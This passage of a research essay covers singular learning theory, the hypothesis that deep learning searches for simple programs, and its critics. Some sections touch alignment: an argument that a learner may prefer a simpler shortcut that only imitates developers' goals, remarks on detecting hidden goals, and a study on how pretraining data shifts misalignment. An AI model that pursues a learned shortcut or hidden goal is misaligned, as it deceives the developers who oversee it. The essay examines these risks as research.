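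In a third test, which comes closer to an audit, the researchers gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained the classifier until it had memorized them. Memorizing an exception takes precise weights, so the loss on a mislabelled image should vary more as the weights change. The loss variance averaged 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for normal ones, and a random mislabelled image had a higher variance than a random normal one about 96% of the time. The kernel can therefore be used to find suspicious examples. But it shows correlation, not causation, so establishing what the network does with those examples takes further experiments.

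### From data to structure to alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for why this matters to alignment. Furman did not co-write this position paper, but four of its eight authors have published with Furman. The paper starts from how developers shape models' behaviour today, by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These methods all change the data a model learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines what the model does in new situations. Developers control the data and care about the resulting behaviour, but they understand little about the steps between them.

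Testing isn't enough, because networks with the same training loss can work differently inside and so behave differently on inputs that nobody tested. A model that pursues what its developers want may be indistinguishable on the training data from one that has learned a convenient imitation.

One might hope to fix this with better data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use SLT to argue that even perfect data may not be enough. Suppose the aligned solution is the single best fit, but follows many subtle rules, while a shortcut that ignores the rare cases is slightly worse and much simpler. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

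n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ,

where Δλ is the aligned solution's extra complexity and Δℓ is the loss it saves. If the shortcut fails so rarely that it costs only 0.0001 in average loss, and its learning coefficient is lower by 1,000, the learner prefers it until n reaches about 190 million examples. These numbers are invented, and the paper offers no estimate of either quantity for a real model. They do show why rare cases are the worrying ones: the rarer the failure, the smaller Δℓ becomes, and the longer the shortcut survives.

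Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and others as evidence that something similar happens under SGD. Small transformers learning linear regression first approached a simple solution with a low LLC, then moved to a more complex one with a lower loss. In this experiment, however, the simple solution generalized and the complex one memorized. A preference for simplicity can help or hurt alignment, depending on which solution is simpler.

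The formula itself may also be inaccurate at realistic amounts of data. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula holds in the limit of unlimited data, but argues that at realistic amounts the error could be enormous in networks with very many weights, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. If so, the inequality above may be of little use for predicting when a large model abandons a shortcut.

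Evidence that doesn't depend on SLT supports the first part of the argument, that data shape alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment measured how data affected behaviour without examining the structure that connects them, so it also lends some support to the view that trial and error is enough.

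Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that view with the history of steam engines. Engineers improved them for decades by tinkering, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety required a theory of heat. They expect advanced AI to push the world similarly far outside the AI's training conditions. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't establish that the theory AI needs is SLT, or that anyone can work it out in time. They grant that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach. They also acknowledge a gap in their own programme, since most of SLT assumes independent examples from a fixed source, while in reinforcement learning a model's actions affect the data it learns from next.

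Furman seems to have made few public statements on alignment. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Furman argued that early alignment research suffered because nobody knew what kind of system would lead to human-level AI. Furman's view was that now that deep learning looks like that kind of system, what researchers learn about today's models should carry over at least partly to later ones. Furman added that theoretical work without empirical feedback is "on thin ice", a view consistent with these papers, which pair each definition with an experiment.

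By that standard, the case for alignment is far from established. None of the experiments with the BIF or the loss kernel tests for misalignment. They find mislabelled photographs, related words and families of animals, in models far smaller than frontier models. Detecting a hidden goal would be harder, because nobody has a labelled set of hidden goals to check the results against, and a correlation between losses doesn't identify a model's goals.

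### Resolution

Several of Furman's collaborators are now pursuing this programme on a larger scale. In 2026 Hoogland, Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus founded Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit that launched as Sequent, with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Other Timaeus researchers are joining, but the launch announcement doesn't name Furman. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs.

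The founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They plan to pursue many approaches at once, automate much of the research with AI, and publish the obstacles if that is all they find.

The founders expect SLT to supply "knobs" for training. It might identify when an intervention would change a model's behaviour most, but it can't determine what the behaviour should be. For that they look to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. A proof that honest play is the best strategy helps only if training reaches that strategy. They hope that learning theory, including SLT, can predict which strategies training will reach.

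## The hypothesis that deep learning searches for simple programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, using a feasible amount of computation. Furman presents this as a hypothesis and says it isn't original, since some version of it is common at frontier labs, though not in machine learning at large. Furman's contribution is to collect the evidence and explain what a rigorous version would need.

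The model for such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a 10-bit program begins with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The method discards programs that contradict the data and predicts with a weighted average of the rest. On any sequence of data, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor's complexity. But the method is uncomputable, and even the best approximations take exponential time. If deep learning does something similar, it must use a shortcut that nobody yet understands.

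### What counts as a program

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. This is narrower than the trivial sense in which any neural network is a program because a computer can run it. Without the limit on inputs, a single piece could be a lookup table listing the answer for every possible input. Furman compares a network's architecture to a chip of generic logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration takes the same number of bits to write down, but some leave most of the blocks unused and so produce a much simpler circuit.

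The parameters thus determine an "effective program", which determines the function. Two networks can compute the same function with different programs. For example, one might add numbers modulo 113 by storing all 12,769 answers, and another by using a general method.

One reader of the essay argued that the claim should be that training finds simple functions rather than simple programs, because performance on new inputs depends only on the function. Furman replied that a function is simple if a short program for it exists, whereas gradient descent works only with the implementation it currently has. Two networks can compute the same function and still have different gradients, so training can lead them to different solutions. That is a good reason to keep programs in an account of training. The reader has a point about generalization, and Furman agreed that the explanation also depends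 on a fact about the world, that real-world tasks have simple solutions.

Another reader, with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab, objected to the name "program synthesis" because it already refers to practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples. The reader thought "program induction" would be closer. Furman preferred "synthesis" because gradient descent seems to build a solution gradually instead of testing candidates one by one. After they had clarified the terms, the reader wondered what else neural networks could be doing. The loosest form of the hypothesis therefore rules out very little. The substantive claim is that training favours simple programs over complex ones.

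### Evidence from inside trained networks

Furman considers the algorithms that researchers have found inside networks to be the strongest evidence. One comes from a case of grokking, in which a small transformer learned addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. After the memorizing phase, its weights showed that it had placed the numbers around circles, which turns adding numbers into adding angles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. To add a and b, the network combines their sines and cosines and scores each candidate answer c by a sum of terms of the form

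cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over a small set of frequencies. For 32 + 41, the correct answer, 73, gives 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 74 gives 0.998 at k = 1, which is hard to tell apart from 1, but −0.94 at k = 50. Using several frequencies therefore makes the right answer stand out. Researchers can check each part of the algorithm by disabling it.

Both the memorized table and the algorithm fit the training pairs, so something other than fit must have favoured the algorithm. Here it was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the researchers had added to the training. Furman concedes that it is unclear how far this explanation extends. The cleanest example therefore shows that a network can find an algorithm, but not that deep learning generally favours simple ones.

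The other main example is InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and others traced the connections between neurons. Early neurons respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts such as eyes, wheels and windows. A neuron that detects cars takes its input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network also uses the same edge detectors for many categories, a kind of reuse that is typical of programs but absent from lookup tables.

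Such clean results are rare, and most networks look messy inside. Furman answers this objection with a thought experiment about neuroscientists who study a microprocessor running Atari games. They would not discover how it works by measuring and disabling single transistors, even though it runs programs. One transistor might help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Furman suspects that networks also run programs that are not organized by neuron. The analogy shows that messiness doesn't refute the hypothesis, but if clean and messy networks are both compatible with it, it needs other evidence to support it.

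### Three indirect arguments

Because clean examples are so rare, Furman's essay also argues from what networks can do. Its first argument starts from a standard theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons. For arbitrary functions, the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A table that distinguishes ten levels of each input, for example, has 100 entries for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. A one-megapixel image has about a million inputs. Since networks of practical size can classify images, the functions they learn must have some special structure.

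Furman proposes that this structure is compositionality. If a circuit of simple logic gates can compute something efficiently, so can a neural network of comparable size. Deep networks can also compactly represent some functions that shallow networks can represent only with exponentially many weights, and these tend to be functions computed step by step. Furman admits that many of these functions are artificial and that the special structure could be something else. The argument also shows only that good networks exist, not that training can find them.

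The second argument is that a preference for simple programs would explain why the same network can generalize from real labels and memorize random ones. A short program can capture much of what makes a photograph a cat, such as pointed ears and whiskers. For random labels, no program is much shorter than the list of answers, so the network learns the list. The same preference could also explain why larger networks often do better, since they offer more ways to reach the simple program without losing the preference for it. But any bias towards simplicity, even one unrelated to programs, would explain these facts equally well.

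The last argument is that different networks tend to converge on similar representations. Networks with different random starting weights, or even different architectures, often represent their inputs so similarly that a linear transformation turns one representation into the other. Furman suggests that they are finding the same few good programs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the similarity grows as models become larger and better. But they caution that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity, and they cite evidence that it may come from structure in the data. If it does, good learners should converge whether or not they search for programs.

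### Two gaps

The first gap Furman names is how discrete programs can exist in a continuous weight space. Changing an addition to a subtraction produces a different program, with nothing in between, whereas a network's behaviour changes gradually as its weights do. If network A has a subroutine that network B lacks, there is no obvious point on a continuous path from A to B at which the subroutine disappears. The claim that networks learn programs isn't precise until someone can say which weights implement which program.

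Degeneracy may provide the missing boundaries. If a neuron has a single outgoing weight v, changing its incoming weights generally changes what the network does as long as v is nonzero. When v is exactly zero, the incoming weights can take any value without effect. The network's behaviour changes smoothly as v approaches zero, but the number of directions in which the weights can move without changing that behaviour jumps at zero. Such a jump could mark where a larger program becomes a smaller one. Algebraic geometry studies sets with this kind of structure, and SLT connects them to learning. Furman credits these ideas mainly to Murfet and his students, and leaves the mathematics for later work.

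The other gap is how gradient descent finds good programs without an exponential search. Furman looks for the answer in the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. The weights affect the loss only through this function, and the loss is a simple measure of the function's distance from the target. Methods that work much less well, such as polynomial fitting, use the same measure, so the map is probably what makes deep learning work better.

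The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² shows how the map affects training. If a and b are both 0.01, increasing the product ab would lower the loss at a rate of about 2. But increasing a alone lowers it at a rate of only about 0.02, because a has little effect on the product while b is small. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, even though the loss is 1. Furman thinks degeneracy influences SGD in this way, by slowing training near degenerate weights and making them hard to leave.

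Furman also speculates that the map places related programs near each other, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a solution in stages, the way deep linear networks learn one rank at a time. This part of the essay is a sketch. It assumes that the choice of optimizer is secondary, and it doesn't define what makes two programs neighbours.

Some simple programs, such as pseudorandom functions and parities, have no such path leading to them. The task in a parity problem is to determine whether an odd number of k chosen bits, out of n, are 1. With n = 100 and k = 10, the program is very short, because specifying which bits matter takes only about 44 bits. But the time that gradient descent needs grows roughly as n^k, which here is 10²⁰. One reader recalled an experiment that combined simple image classifications in the same way. Training stopped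 working at around four of them, but reached twenty when the network was also given the intermediate answers as targets. Furman accepts that simplicity is not enough for training to find a program, and guesses that a Bayesian account could be "like 80% of the story", with the dynamics of training explaining the rest.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to supply some of it. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the local learning coefficient affects how easily the weights move. In their model, SGD settles into a version of the Bayesian posterior adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. To test this, they trained many small networks on a toy classification problem and grouped the solutions into clusters. The adjusted posterior gave each cluster nearly the same share of solutions as SGD did. But they had tuned one setting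 of the adjustment to fit the SGD results, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory also assumes that training reaches an approximate steady state and doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple program?

Furman warns against closing both gaps at once by arguing that learning favours simple programs because it favours a low LLC and the LLC measures complexity. The LLC describes how much room a solution has in weight space, and the roomiest solutions may not be the simplest programs.

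Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) made this its central objection to SLT. Skalse was responding to claims like the one in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a summary of a talk, that SLT explains why neural networks generalize. Skalse argued that how a Bayesian learner generalizes depends on its prior and its parameter-function map. SLT's theorems hold for a huge variety of both, including ones that generalize badly, so they can't explain why neural networks generalize well. The theorems also describe the limit of unlimited data, where good generalization is unsurprising.

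Skalse's example was a polynomial with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The constant 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse said x⁴ has the lower local learning coefficient, λ, although the constant is simpler. One commenter thought this was backwards, and a calculation largely supports the commenter. If the loss compares whole polynomials, λ is 5/2 for both functions, and the multiplicity breaks the tie in favour of the constant, at 11 compared with 7 for x⁴.

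Skalse's general point still holds, because it is easy to build a model that illustrates it. In the model f(x) = a³ + bx, the constant function 1 has λ = 1, but the function x has λ = 2/3, because cubing a flattens the loss around a = 0. The more complicated function therefore has the lower coefficient. Skalse agreed that the polynomial example was artificial and that a low coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in actual neural networks, but objected that SLT doesn't prove this.

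Murfet replied that he thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, but that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. SLT does narrow that second question to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data. Skalse accepted this as an exact statement of the criticism.

Another commenter sketched the start of a possible answer. If a narrow network could have generated the data, a wider network that fits the data has spare neurons. These create extra free directions, which lower the coefficient. Simple data would then have low-coefficient solutions, provided that the network width needed to generate data is a good measure of its simplicity.

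Skalse preferred to explain generalization directly through the parameter-function map. The probability that randomly chosen weights give a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity. On this view, SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. But a commenter pointed out that any map with a short description must make very complex functions rare. This is true of polynomial fitting, which often generalizes poorly. An explanation of generalization therefore needs to show why neural networks make so many useful simple functions likely, and neither Skalse's account nor SLT has done so.

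### Solomonoff's distribution and the learning coefficient

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a direct link between the two notions of simplicity. Let M(Xⁿ) be the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to n data points before seeing them. Minus its logarithm is, in effect, the length of the best code for the data. For a broad class of computable models,

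−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where w₀ is the best setting of the weights. The right-hand side is Watanabe's free energy.

The proof constructs a program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program picks a region of the weight space at random, prints a data point according to the model there, and keeps narrowing the region as it goes on. It narrows the region quickly enough that the error at step t is at most 1/t², so the errors add up to at most π²/6 however long the program runs. The program's probabilities therefore stay within a factor of about five of the Bayesian learner's. Solomonoff's method includes this program in its average, so M can't be much smaller than the Bayesian learner's probabilities.

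Suppose a model has a million weights and is trained on a million examples. If the model were regular, the bound's λ log n term would be about 10 million bits. With λ = 1,000, it would be about 20,000 bits. So if the model fits well, a low coefficient guarantees a short description of the data.

The result doesn't establish Furman's hypothesis. It has no matching lower bound, so data with a high coefficient might still have a much shorter description of another kind. The bounded term includes the length of the model's own description. The theorem applies even to models that are nothing like neural networks, and it doesn't cover SGD. The program in the proof, which draws weights at random, is not the effective program inside a trained network, and λ does not measure the effective program's length.

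Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reach a conclusion close to Furman's without relying on SLT. They start from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and as many of them map 0 to 9 as to 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because generalizing from them to the next problem raises the same difficulty. Every learner therefore needs some initial bias.

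They argue for a bias towards programs that are short given all the information available to the learner. They prove that a rival method can beat this form of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. Letting the learner use every programming language it has access to answers the old objection that what counts as simple depends on the language.

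The theorem is about an ideal learner, and the evidence that neural networks resemble it is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that wide networks devote a disproportionate share of their weight space to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They add that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs. They leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical optimizers.
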